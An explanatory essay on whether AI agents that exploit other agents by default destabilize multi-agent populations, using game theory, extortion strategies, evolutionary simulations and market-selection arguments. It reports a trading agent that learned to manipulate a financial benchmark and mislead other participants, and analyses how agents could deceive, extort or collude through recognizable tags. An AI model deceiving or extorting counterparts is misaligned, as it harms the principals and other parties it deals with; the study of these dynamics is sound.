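# Whether exploitation by default destabilizes ecosystems of interacting AI agents

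## What counts as exploitation, and what would count as destabilizing

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on behalf of a person or organization, its principal, by taking actions such as placing bids, negotiating prices, booking services or trading shares. As agents spread, they increasingly deal with other agents whose interests they do not represent. One of these counterparts may have a weakness, such as a habit of accepting the first offer, which the agent can exploit for profit or leave alone. Exploitation by default is the policy of profiting from such weaknesses whenever the agent expects a gain, unless instructed otherwise.

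How this policy affects a whole population of agents is an open question. Some people expect it to cause lying and pre-emptive hostility until everyone is worse off. Others expect it to work like market competition, where bad strategies lose, which gives their owners a reason to improve them.

### Safe play and profitable play

Game theory is the mathematics of encounters like these. A game consists of the players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what it expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by deviating alone. Strategies that form a Nash equilibrium are called equilibrium play.

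In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its only equilibrium is to choose each move at random with probability one third (*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, 2020). This strategy earns 0 on average against any opponent, even a very bad one. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the example of an opponent who always plays rock. Equilibrium play still earns 0 on average against that opponent, while always playing paper earns 1.

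A counterpart with a less blatant weakness might play rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. An agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. This is exploitation in the game-theoretic sense, because the agent departs from play that is safe against anyone to profit from a predicted weakness of a particular counterpart.

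An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent can be exploited itself. If it always plays paper, it loses every round to anyone who predicts this and plays scissors. *StratFormer* (2026) measures this exposure as exploitability, the most an opponent can gain over the equilibrium payoff by countering a strategy. The player who favors rock has an exploitability of 0.25, while the agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1. Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to facing the player who favors rock and 1 − *p* to facing one who always plays scissors. Its expected payoff from playing paper is 0.25*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8.

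Successful exploitation depends heavily on the quality of the prediction. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a simple method, which is to play the equilibrium for a fixed number of opening rounds, count the opponent's moves, and then switch to the best response. If an opponent plays 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors in a hundred rounds, the player should play scissors more often. If no clear weakness appears, it is prudent to stay with the equilibrium. Counting can mislead because the apparent weakness may be bait. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) say that existing methods are often vulnerable to both modelling errors and deceptive adversaries. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe more cautious algorithms that exploit an opponent's mistakes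 while guaranteeing, in expectation, at least what equilibrium play would earn.

### Where there is a joint gain to lose

We can't use rock-paper-scissors to study whether exploitation harms a population, because the payoffs always add up to zero. We need a mixed-motive game for that, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table uses the payoffs that, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, are the most common in the literature. The agent's payoff comes first.

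| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that cooperation becomes feasible when the players meet repeatedly and don't know in advance how many rounds they will play.

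Two cooperators earn a combined 6 points a round. If one defects, the total falls to 5, because the defector gains 2 and the other player loses 3. If the injured party then defects as well, the total falls to 2. The victim's response therefore accounts for three of the four lost points, and the original defection for one. Other payoffs would give a different ratio, but the example shows why the argument over exploitation is largely about how victims respond.

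The definition of exploitation is harder to apply in this setting than in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium play is also safe against anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the safe strategy is to always defect, which guarantees at least 1 point a round, and an agent that wants more has to risk earning less. Strictly, then, an agent that defects against everybody is playing safe rather than exploiting anyone. An exploiter cooperates where it has to, looks for a counterpart that does not retaliate, and defects against that one. Over ten rounds, steady defection earns 50 points against a counterpart that always cooperates. Against a reciprocator, which cooperates with cooperators and withdraws cooperation from defectors, it earns 14 points (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). Steady cooperation would earn 30 against either. Writers on the dilemma often use "exploit"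 more loosely, for any gain at a cooperator's expense.

### Outplaying, deception and extortion

"Exploitation" refers to three distinct kinds of conduct, which differ in how much a victim can learn from experiencing them.

Outplaying a counterpart means profiting from its mistakes without misleading or threatening it, such as by always playing paper against an agent that plays rock too often. The loser can tell from its own record that it lost because it played too much rock.

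Deception is causing a counterpart to hold a false belief to gain from it, as when a used-car dealer makes a bad car look sound. Software can learn to deceive through training alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a trading agent, trained to maximize profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other participants about the state of the market. A deceived counterpart may never find out that it lost, or why.

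Extortion is a strategy that rewards the other player for cooperating but gives the extortioner a larger share of the gain. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* describes how an extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can ensure that its payoff is at least as large as its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. The implicit threat is that both players will earn less if the opponent stops cooperating. Hammond and colleagues also use the word for open threats, such as ransomware, where an attacker locks a victim's data and demands payment for its return.

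Conduct can meet any of these definitions without being wrong. A poker bluff is deception by the wording above, but poker players accept it as part of the game. Moral philosophers mostly use "exploitation" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, and sets aside the chess player who exploits a hole in an opponent's defence as a case that nobody condemns. Some philosophers disagree, including Wood (1995), who holds in *Exploitation* that exploitation means taking advantage of a vulnerability and is not wrong by definition, although we typically regard it as wrong.

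Exploitation in the moral sense does not necessarily make a population of agents unstable. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer observed that some exploitation leaves both parties better off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hiker is lost in the desert and the only seller around wants $1,000 for some water. The price is unfair, but she would rather pay than die. The unfair price reduces her share of the surplus, which is the total gain that a deal creates for all parties compared with no deal. In another example from the same entry, a seller would accept $50 for a second-hand television and a buyer would pay $100. At a price of $75 each gains $25, so the surplus is $50. At $95 the seller gains $45 and the buyer $5, which may well be unfair, but the surplus is still $50. It disappears only if the sale falls through. A population of agents could therefore be perfectly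 stable even if it were full of unfair bargains. Even scrupulous agents could lose most of their surplus if they didn't trust each other enough to trade.

### Signs of a destabilized population

A change destabilizes a population if it leads to lower joint gains, less truthful communication or more conflict, and the population does not recover without outside help. An observer can check for each part of this definition.

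Lost surplus is the easiest to measure when the payoffs are known, since one only has to add them up. Hammond and colleagues instead count an outcome of a mixed-motive game as conflict if it lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that one player could do better without another doing worse. By their standard, one-sided defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not conflict, because every alternative leaves the defector with less than its 5 points. It does lose surplus, though, because the two players' payoffs add up to one point less than under mutual cooperation.

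A fall in truthful communication can show up as a rising share of false messages, if someone can check them. It can also happen without anyone lying. In the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, good cars go unsold because buyers cannot take a seller's word that a car is good. An observer should therefore check both whether messages are true and whether anyone still acts on them.

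Hostile acts include refusing to deal, blocking and attacking. A raw count of them is misleading, because a population that shuts out known cheats may be working very well. Hammond and colleagues note that willingness to punish defectors is critical to sustaining cooperation in many contexts. A more informative measure is defensive hostility, which means hostile acts against counterparts that have done nothing yet, in anticipation of being exploited.

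Failure to recover after a shock would also count as destabilizing. If a burst of exploitation halves the surplus but the surplus recovers once the exploiters have gone, the exploitation disturbed the population without destabilizing it. It is often hard to tell whether a real system would have recovered by itself, because someone intervenes. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the fall, and a temporary halt in trading interrupted it. It is unknown what the algorithms would have done without the halt. Populations of learning agents can also cycle, which is not necessarily dangerous, so an observer has to watch for longer than one cycle before calling a low point permanent.

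### The two arguments

The argument that exploitation destabilizes has four steps.

1. Exploiting a counterpart pays the agent that does it.
2. Potential victims cannot tell exploiters from other agents in advance.
3. They therefore protect themselves against everyone, by hiding their intentions, lying or striking first.
4. These defences spoil deals from which both sides would have gained, so joint gains fall.

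People who worry about this chain now often use terms from a February 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues. The report sorts the dangers of many interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors that can cause them. One factor, selection pressures, could strengthen the first step over time. Developers and users copy agents that perform well and discard the rest, so if exploitation improves performance, exploitative agents multiply. Training that scores agents relative to one another could also favour aggression, deception and spite. Another factor, information asymmetries, where one party knows something the other does not, underlies the second step. An agent that is unsure about its counterpart has to weigh the benefit of demanding more against the risk of refusal, so some mutually profitable deals fail. More capable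 agents would not necessarily do better, because the problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

Agents could promise not to exploit each other, but by default others have little reason to trust an agent that can hide its actions and that its deployer can create or delete at will. Commitment devices would make such promises more believable, but they would also make threats more believable, and other agents can adapt to exploit one that rigidly commits to cooperating.

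This is a catalogue of mechanisms, with measurements of only some of them. Hammond and colleagues say they barely discuss the benefits of multi-agent systems, and the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, its announcement of the work, that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged.

The opposing argument, that exploitation disciplines, is shorter.

1. Losses to exploiters reveal which strategies are weak.
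2. The principals who bear the losses repair or replace those strategies.
3. Exploiters find fewer victims, and exploitation declines.

Hammond and colleagues describe nearly the same process but classify it as a risk. Agents that exploit each other's weaknesses force each other to fix those weaknesses, and they acquire new capabilities along the way. The self-play that produced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, worked like this. They worry that the same process among agents in open use will produce ever greater capabilities for ends that nobody understands. AlphaGo's training is good evidence that exploitation improves players, but because Go is a zero-sum game with no joint gains to destroy, it doesn't show how exploitation affects trade between them.

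The weak point of the disciplining argument is the word "repair", which covers changes with very different outcomes. Suppose the weak strategy is to always cooperate. Its owner can turn it into a reciprocator, so that exploitation is no longer worthwhile and two such agents still earn 6 points a round between them. The owner can also make it always defect, which stops exploitation too but leaves every pair earning 2. Exploitation declines in both cases, but in the second the population loses two thirds of its surplus.

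The argument also depends on the kind of exploitation. It fits outplaying well, because both the loss and its cause are visible. Successful deception can hide the cause. Extortion leaves the victim better off than if it had refused, so a principal who compares the deal with no deal will see nothing to repair.

Some of the premises are easy to test. Researchers can test whether exploitation benefits the exploiter by running the same agent with and without it in the same population, long enough for the counterparts to respond. They can test whether it matters that victims cannot recognize exploiters by showing some agents their counterparts' records and withholding the records from others. They can add up the surplus in any game with known payoffs. Motives are harder to test, because agents that turn secretive after exploiters arrive may have done so for another reason. Finding out requires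 a comparison with a population that met no exploiters.

The premise about principals is almost impossible to test in the laboratory. A simulation replaces the owner with an updating rule, which repairs whatever its programmer designed it to repair. Researchers would need to observe deployed software to learn how quickly real firms notice a loss, and whether they respond with a better strategy or a more suspicious one. An experiment of fixed length also cannot show that a population will never recover, only that it had not recovered when the experiment stopped.

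## Evolutionary models: whether exploiters last in a population

Evolutionary game theory assumes that strategies earning more than average become more common and the others become rarer, rather than that an owner repairs a losing strategy. The standard form of this rule is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share *x* of a large population grows at the rate *x*(*w* − *w̄*), where *w* is the points the strategy earns per round and *w̄* is the population average. A strategy with a 10% share that earns half a point above the average therefore grows at 5 percentage points per unit of time. As its share grows, the mix of opponents changes, which changes what every strategy earns.

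The equation comes from biology, where it describes reproduction, but it can also describe imitation. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, include this reading, in which a newcomer picks a successful member of the population as a mentor and copies it. Firms that adopt whichever agent seems to be doing well behave roughly like this. A strategy can invade a population if a few newcomers playing it earn more than the residents do.

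### How extortion works

Until 2012, game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. A computer scientist and a physicist, Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a whole family of strategies that can. With the payoffs used in the previous section (5, 3, 1 and 0), an extortion strategy enforces this relation between the two players' long-run averages, whatever the opponent does:

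(own payoff − 1) = χ × (other's payoff − 1)

The 1 is each player's payoff from mutual defection, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times its opponent's.

An extortioner needs to remember only the last round. For χ = 3, Press and Dyson give a strategy with the following chances of cooperating.

| Last round | (own − 1) − 3 × (other − 1) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
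|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows why the strategy works. Each entry, divided by 26, is the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating, where the starting chance is taken as 1 if it has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. For example, after mutual cooperation the chance drops from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the number of times a player switches into cooperation can differ from the number of times it switches out by at most one. The middle column must therefore average zero too, which is the extortion formula. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof along these lines, without the determinants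 that Press and Dyson used.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and its opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.91, the same figures Press and Dyson report. The pair's joint payoff is 5.64 a round, against 6 for two cooperators, so successful extortion wastes very little, and most of the extortioner's profit comes from its opponent.

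The victim's best response is to keep cooperating, because anything that raises its own score raises the extortioner's score three times as fast. Press and Dyson simulated a victim that improves its strategy in small steps against an extortioner with χ = 5. In all ten plotted runs, the victim ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. They have no proof that this always happens. They did prove that remembering more rounds gives the victim no advantage.

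A victim that understands it is being extorted can instead defect, accepting a loss in the hope that the extortioner will lower its demand. This only makes sense if the extortioner will notice and can change its strategy. Experiments with people fit this reasoning fairly well. Hilbe et al. (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, paired people with computer programs and found that extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, while generous programs earned less than theirs. According to *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and the subjects knew they were playing against a computer. An agent whose strategy is visibly fixed may be a better extortioner than a person, since its victims don't expect it to relent.

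### A population with extortioners in it

An extortioner that meets only cooperators does very well, but if its success makes it more common, it will soon meet other extortioners. The next table gives the long-run average payoff that each strategy in the left column earns against each of the others when no one makes mistakes. The reciprocator is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move.

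| | Extortioner (χ = 3) | Unconditional cooperator | Reciprocator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reciprocator | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

When two extortioners meet, each forces its own gain above 1 to be three times the other's. Both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 1. Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1, which forces equal scores, so an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also get 1 each.

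Suppose a population consists of unconditional cooperators and a share *e* of extortioners. An extortioner averages *e* + (1 − *e*) × 41/11 points, and a cooperator averages *e* × 21/11 + (1 − *e*) × 3. The two are equal at *e* = 4/9. Below that share extortioners earn more than cooperators and spread, and above it they earn less and shrink, so their share settles at 4/9. Everyone then averages about 2.5 points, down from 3 before the extortioners arrived. Greedier extortion lowers the average further. At χ = 5, the share of extortioners settles at 62% and the average is 2.1.

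A few reciprocators couldn't invade this population, because they would average (4/9) × 1 + (5/9) × 3 ≈ 2.1, which is below 2.5. They do as well as the unconditional cooperators against everyone except the extortioners, whose demands they refuse, earning 0.91 points a round less as a result. Hilbe and colleagues write that tit-for-tat can invade a mix of this kind in the donation game, a version of the dilemma in which cooperating means giving up some points to give the other player more. The same comparison seems to rule that out too, because in that game an unconditional cooperator still gets something from an extortioner and a reciprocator gets nothing.

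Unconditional defectors can invade, because they would average (4/9) × 1 + (5/9) × 5 ≈ 3.2. Once they are in, they earn more than extortioners as long as any cooperators are left. The cooperators, who earn nothing against defectors, eventually die out, leaving a mixture of extortioners and defectors in which everyone earns 1. The extortioners alone lower the population's average payoff by about half a point, and the defectors they fail to keep out lower it by another point and a half.

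This state is bad, but it need not last. Reciprocators earn 1 from everyone in it and 3 from each other, so even a few of them earn more than average. In short games they must be slightly more common to spread, because they lose the first round to every defector. In the ten-round games of the previous section, they spread among defectors once they make up about 6% of the population. So if new reciprocators occasionally appear, the population recovers, which by the definition used here means the extortioners disturbed it but did not destabilize it.

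A population of reciprocators is then well protected, because an extortioner arriving there earns 1 while the residents earn 3. But unconditional cooperators also earn 3 in such a population, so their share can drift upward. Defectors can invade when that share exceeds half of the population, and extortioners can invade when it exceeds about 73%. A long period without exploiters can thus leave a population more exposed to them. This supports the disciplining argument, since occasional exploitation removes strategies that don't retaliate.

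### Axelrod's tournaments and later ones

The political scientist Robert Axelrod saw exploiters rise and fall in this way about 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against each other. Tit-for-tat won, as *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* recounts. It won again in a second tournament with about sixty entries, whose designers knew the results of the first.

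Some designers in the second tournament set out to profit from weak opponents. A program called Tester defected in the first round to see whether its opponent would retaliate. If the opponent did, Tester cooperated and then played tit-for-tat. If not, it kept defecting every other round. Tester took many points from programs that didn't retaliate, but it finished in the lower half of the table because its opening defection lowered its score in so many other games.

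Another program, Harrington, did much better. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod reports that it was the only program in the top fifteen that would ever defect first. He then simulated successive generations in which programs became more common in proportion to their scores. Harrington's share of the population grew for about two hundred generations. By then the weak programs it profited from were disappearing, and it began to lose ground to tit-for-tat and other cooperative programs. By the thousandth generation it had almost disappeared.

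Harrington's fall in Axelrod's simulation is the best-known evidence that exploitation limits itself. But the result depends on Axelrod adding no new programs, so weak programs that died out never came back. Where inexperienced agents keep arriving, as they would in a growing market, an exploiter doesn't run out of victims, and its population settles at the level the supply of newcomers can support.

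The results of one or two tournaments also depend heavily on which strategies were entered. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, make this criticism of research on extortion, most of which tests a known extortion strategy against a chosen set of opponents. They developed a way to detect extortion instead of assuming it. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all of them. The best performers usually cooperated at first, reacted quickly to defection, and were generous, adaptable and "a little envious", meaning that they did not mind coming out slightly ahead of an opponent. These results support niceness less strongly than Axelrod's did, but they don't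 favour relentless exploiters either.

### What large populations select for

Exploiters fairly consistently fail to last in simulations where new strategies keep appearing by mutation. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared extortion with its mirror image, generosity. With a generous strategy, either both players get the full payoff of mutual cooperation or the generous player falls further short of it than its opponent does. Stewart and Plotkin started a thousand simulated populations of 100 players with extortion strategies and let successful strategies spread by copying. On average, the populations moved from extortion to generosity.

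Generosity lasts only if it has limits. Stewart and Plotkin derived a condition under which selection does not favor any competing strategy replacing a generous one. To meet it in a population of 100, the generous player can bear at most about twice its opponent's loss when cooperation fails. When they allowed every strategy that remembers one round, the population spent more than 100 times as long near the generous strategies that met this condition as chance would predict, except when the population was very small.

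Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, show why a strategy that wins every direct match can still die out. They matched a strategy related to extortion, which holds any opponent to exactly 2 points a round, against win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The coercive strategy wins each match between them by about 2.45 to 2. But two coercive players hold each other to 2, while two win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 each. Win-stay-lose-shift therefore has the higher average score in any mixed population, and it drives the coercive strategy to extinction from any starting share. Simulations with 1,024 agents agreed with the equations.

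Extortioners may even help a population move from defection to cooperation before other strategies replace them. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations that contained only unconditional defectors and win-stay-lose-shift, and found that these populations could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Adding extortioners helped the populations escape. Extortioners earn the same as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can become common there by chance, and win-stay-lose-shift can then replace them. Adding tit-for-tat had the same effect. Hilbe and colleagues therefore call extortion a catalyst of cooperation, though it was never the most common strategy.

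In these models, exploiters disappear because reciprocators, strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, outgrow them. This supports the disciplining argument, but the discipline comes from selection and does not require anyone to notice a loss or understand its cause. The population also needs a steady supply of new strategies, including some reciprocators. If the principals of AI agents mostly respond to losses by switching to agents that refuse to cooperate at all, the models give no reason to expect the same recovery.

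### Conditions under which exploiters last

Population size matters because players copy strategies based on their relative success. In a population of two, an extortioner never earns less than its opponent, which has nobody else to earn from. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortion lost its advantage once the population had more than about ten members. There will be far more than ten AI agents, but many of them may run on a handful of models. The small-population result could apply if customers choose among three or four models by comparing their results, because a developer would then gain as much from lowering its rivals' scores as from raising its own. It shouldn't apply if each customer considers only whether its own agent earns enough.

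Many copies of one model also meet each other often, which makes extortion less attractive. If one developer's model makes up a share *s* of all agents and uses the χ = 3 extortion strategy against everybody, including its own copies, while all other agents cooperate unconditionally, it averages 41/11 − (30/11)*s*. This falls below 3 once *s* exceeds 27%, so the developer would then earn more by making every copy cooperate. Among independent agents, selection keeps favoring extortion until extortioners reach 44%, because each extortioner still does better than its victims. The standard models leave out the restraint that comes from one developer controlling many copies. This restraint only works if the developer cares about the total for all its customers, and individual customers may still want an exception for their own agent.

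This restraint disappears when copies of a strategy can recognize each other. Adami and Hintze gave their coercive strategy a tag that let it recognize its own kind, so it cooperated with them and coerced everyone else. Against unconditional defectors, to which it loses without the tag, the strategy took over whenever it started with more than 20% of the population. When the opponents could also recognize and cooperate with their own kind, the threshold rose to 69%.

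Adami and Hintze worked out the effect of recognition for the strategy that fixes its opponent's score. For extortion with χ = 3, the payoffs in the table above suggest that recognition is even more powerful. Extortioners that recognize each other, and so earn 3 from each other, beat unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors from any starting share, but they need a majority to beat reciprocators. If they take over, all the agents recognize each other and earn 3 again, so the joint gains recover and the harm falls on those displaced along the way.

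AI agents could have such a tag, since copies of a model may be recognizable by their style or carry credentials from their developer. The advantage lasts only as long as outsiders can't copy the tag. A defector that fakes it earns 5 points a round from an extortioner that mistakes it for one of its own kind. Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived for that reason, although a hard-to-forge credential might last longer than the signals that evolve in nature.

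Extortion does best when exploiters and victims belong to separate populations, as buyers and sellers do, because successful extortioners then don't have to deal with each other. But once they have trained the other side to cooperate, unconditional defection gives them an even higher payoff, and they keep their advantage only if they stick to extortion. In a model of animals and the microbes that live inside them, Hilbe and colleagues found that neither side could extort the other when both evolved at similar speeds. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but in the long run the hosts adopted extortion and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Biologists call this advantage for the slower-evolving side the Red King effect.

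AI agents seem likely to adapt at unequal speeds. A large seller might leave its pricing agent alone for a year while thousands of customers adjust theirs every week. Each adjustment that helps a customer would help the seller more, and the customers would end up cooperating fully on terms that are bad for them. This is the least reassuring of the evolutionary results, although it predicts unfairness rather than collapse. It also assumes that the faster side adapts without recognizing the extortion, whereas customers who recognize it can organize a refusal.

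Whether extortion survives also depends on how players update their strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed players on networks where each dealt only with its neighbours. Extortion never survived when players copied more successful neighbours. When each player instead switched to what would earn more in its current surroundings, extortioners could persist alongside defectors, reciprocators and even unconditional cooperators, provided that defecting was tempting enough or that some players had many more neighbours than others. Tuning an agent against its current counterparts resembles the second rule more than the first, so the disappearance of extortion in the copying models is weak evidence about what would happen with agents tuned this way.

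### When deception pays

In all of these models, players can see what happened in the last round. An exploiter that hides its moves or intentions is much harder to discipline, and a separate group of models covers how a population copes with one.

In economists' models, whether exploiters last depends on whether players can see each other's preferences. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) lets preferences evolve according to the payoffs they produce, and finds that if everyone can see everyone else's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable. In a population of defectors, newcomers who defect against residents but cooperate with each other earn 1 from residents and 3 from each other. Residents always earn 1, so the newcomers spread. Arthur Robson had described this in 1990 as a secret handshake. If preferences are invisible, the newcomers can't find each other,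 and mutual defection survives. Whether partial visibility is enough depends on how much the signal reveals. The 2007 paper finds that a signal that fully reveals preferences can upset an inefficient equilibrium even if players rarely receive it. Pardo's reply, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017), shows that a nearly uninformative signal can't upset any strict equilibrium (one in which every deviation loses something), no matter how often players receive it.

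In Heller and Mohlin's model, players' preferences evolve together with their cleverness, which helps them deceive others but itself lowers fitness. When two players of different levels meet, the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or the players are equally clever, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

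Heller and Mohlin proved that, in games with a way to punish cheats, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the deviation gain, *g*, is no greater than the effective cost of deception, *c*. The deviation gain is the most that a player can gain by departing from the outcome while the other player sticks to it. The effective cost of deception is the cost of a level of cleverness divided by its chance of deceiving a player of the lowest level, taken at the level where this ratio is smallest.

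In the prisoner's dilemma used here, *g* is 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose that cleverness lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 points a round and deceives a simple opponent half the time, so that *c* is 0.5/0.5 = 1. A deceiver among cooperators then earns 5 when it succeeds and at most 3 when it fails, before subtracting the 0.5. It averages up to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, which is more than the 3 a cooperator earns, so cooperation is unstable. If cleverness lowers the payoff by 1.2 points instead, *c* is 2.4, the deceiver averages at most 2.8, and cooperation is stable.

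A population need not settle into deceit even when deception takes little effort. Heller and Mohlin also proved that in generic games, where no two outcomes tie, every stable state is efficient. If deception takes too little effort for the efficient outcome to be stable, there is no stable state, and the population keeps changing. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception because it has no joint gain to protect. Clever and simple players can coexist in that game, because the clever ones win more but lose the difference to the effort of being clever.

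Under the theorem, the argument over exploitation depends on whether an agent loses more by deceiving than it gains. A developer that has trained a model to deceive can copy the skill at almost no extra cost, so for AI agents the loss would have to come mainly from penalties or the computing needed to deceive. Better detection also helps, because halving the success rate of deception doubles *c*. How readily language-model agents deceive in practice is an experimental question. The proof also assumes that equally clever players can read each other's preferences, which is generous for rival companies' software.

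Reciprocity protects a population against open exploiters, but it also favours exploiters that hide. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models conditional cooperators, honest defectors and deceivers, who defect but give up some payoff to conceal it. In one example, a cooperator loses 0.5 points and its partner gains 1.5, so each member of a population of conditional cooperators earns 1 point. The cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors 20% of the time and fail to recognize deceivers as defectors 80% of the time. Deceivers can then invade if concealment lowers their payoff by less than 0.26 points.

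The deceivers then replace the cooperators and are left with nobody to deceive. Honest defectors, whose payoffs aren't reduced by concealment, replace the deceivers in turn. Cooperation doesn't come back, because in this model a few conditional cooperators among honest defectors get lower payoffs than the defectors. This collapse meets the definition of destabilizing, but an observer who saw only the final population would find no deceivers and might conclude that deception had nothing to do with it.

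The outcome changes if cooperators become harder to fool as deceivers become more common. McNally and Jackson assumed, for simplicity, that the chance of missing a deceiver equals the share of the population that isn't deceptive. With the same benefits and costs, and concealment costing 0.15, the population settles at about 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers, and honest defectors can't invade. Everyone earns about 0.47 a round, which is less than half what they would earn without deception but well above the zero they would earn after a complete collapse.

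McNally and Jackson then looked for evidence of this coexistence in nature. They compared 24 primate species, adjusting for brain size, the amount of research on each species and evolutionary relationships, and found that observers had reported more deception in species that cooperate in more ways. Nearly all the reports are anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson present the result as initial support rather than a firm test.

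Reputation can warn cooperators about partners they have never met, but it depends on people passing on true information, which exploiters can falsify too. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, added deceptive messages to a model in which players help those with a good reputation. Players stopped agreeing about who had a good reputation, and cooperation then collapsed.

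## Economic theory: when markets punish poor strategies and when they reward deceit

A strategy can spread through a market without anyone copying it, because owners who make money with their strategies can expand, while those who lose money eventually have to stop. Economists have argued since the 1950s that markets eliminate poor strategies in this way, which is the best theoretical argument that exploitation disciplines agents. Other economists have found that the same pursuit of profit can also reward deceit.

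### How losses remove poor strategies

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian agreed with critics of economic theory that firms know too little about the future to maximize profits, but argued that this made little difference. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), he wrote that "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear". He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on random roads, only one of which has filling stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the cars will be the next day, although none of the drivers planned it.

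Milton Friedman (1953) used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. In a passage reprinted by Evonomics, he wrote that expert billiard players don't solve equations before each shot, but they wouldn't be experts unless they could reach essentially the same result. Similarly, firms that happen to behave profitably gain the means to expand, and the rest lose them. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) restates Alchian's argument in response to behavioural economists, who study the mistakes people make.

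As in the evolutionary models, poor strategies can lose out without anyone identifying what is wrong with them. A travel company whose booking agent overpays for rooms has to charge more, loses customers, and shrinks while a company with a better agent grows. But in Alchian's account, a company needs only some profit to survive, so one that makes good money elsewhere can keep a gullible booking agent for years. The economist Sidney Winter added that if a firm profits without knowing why, other firms can't learn what to copy.

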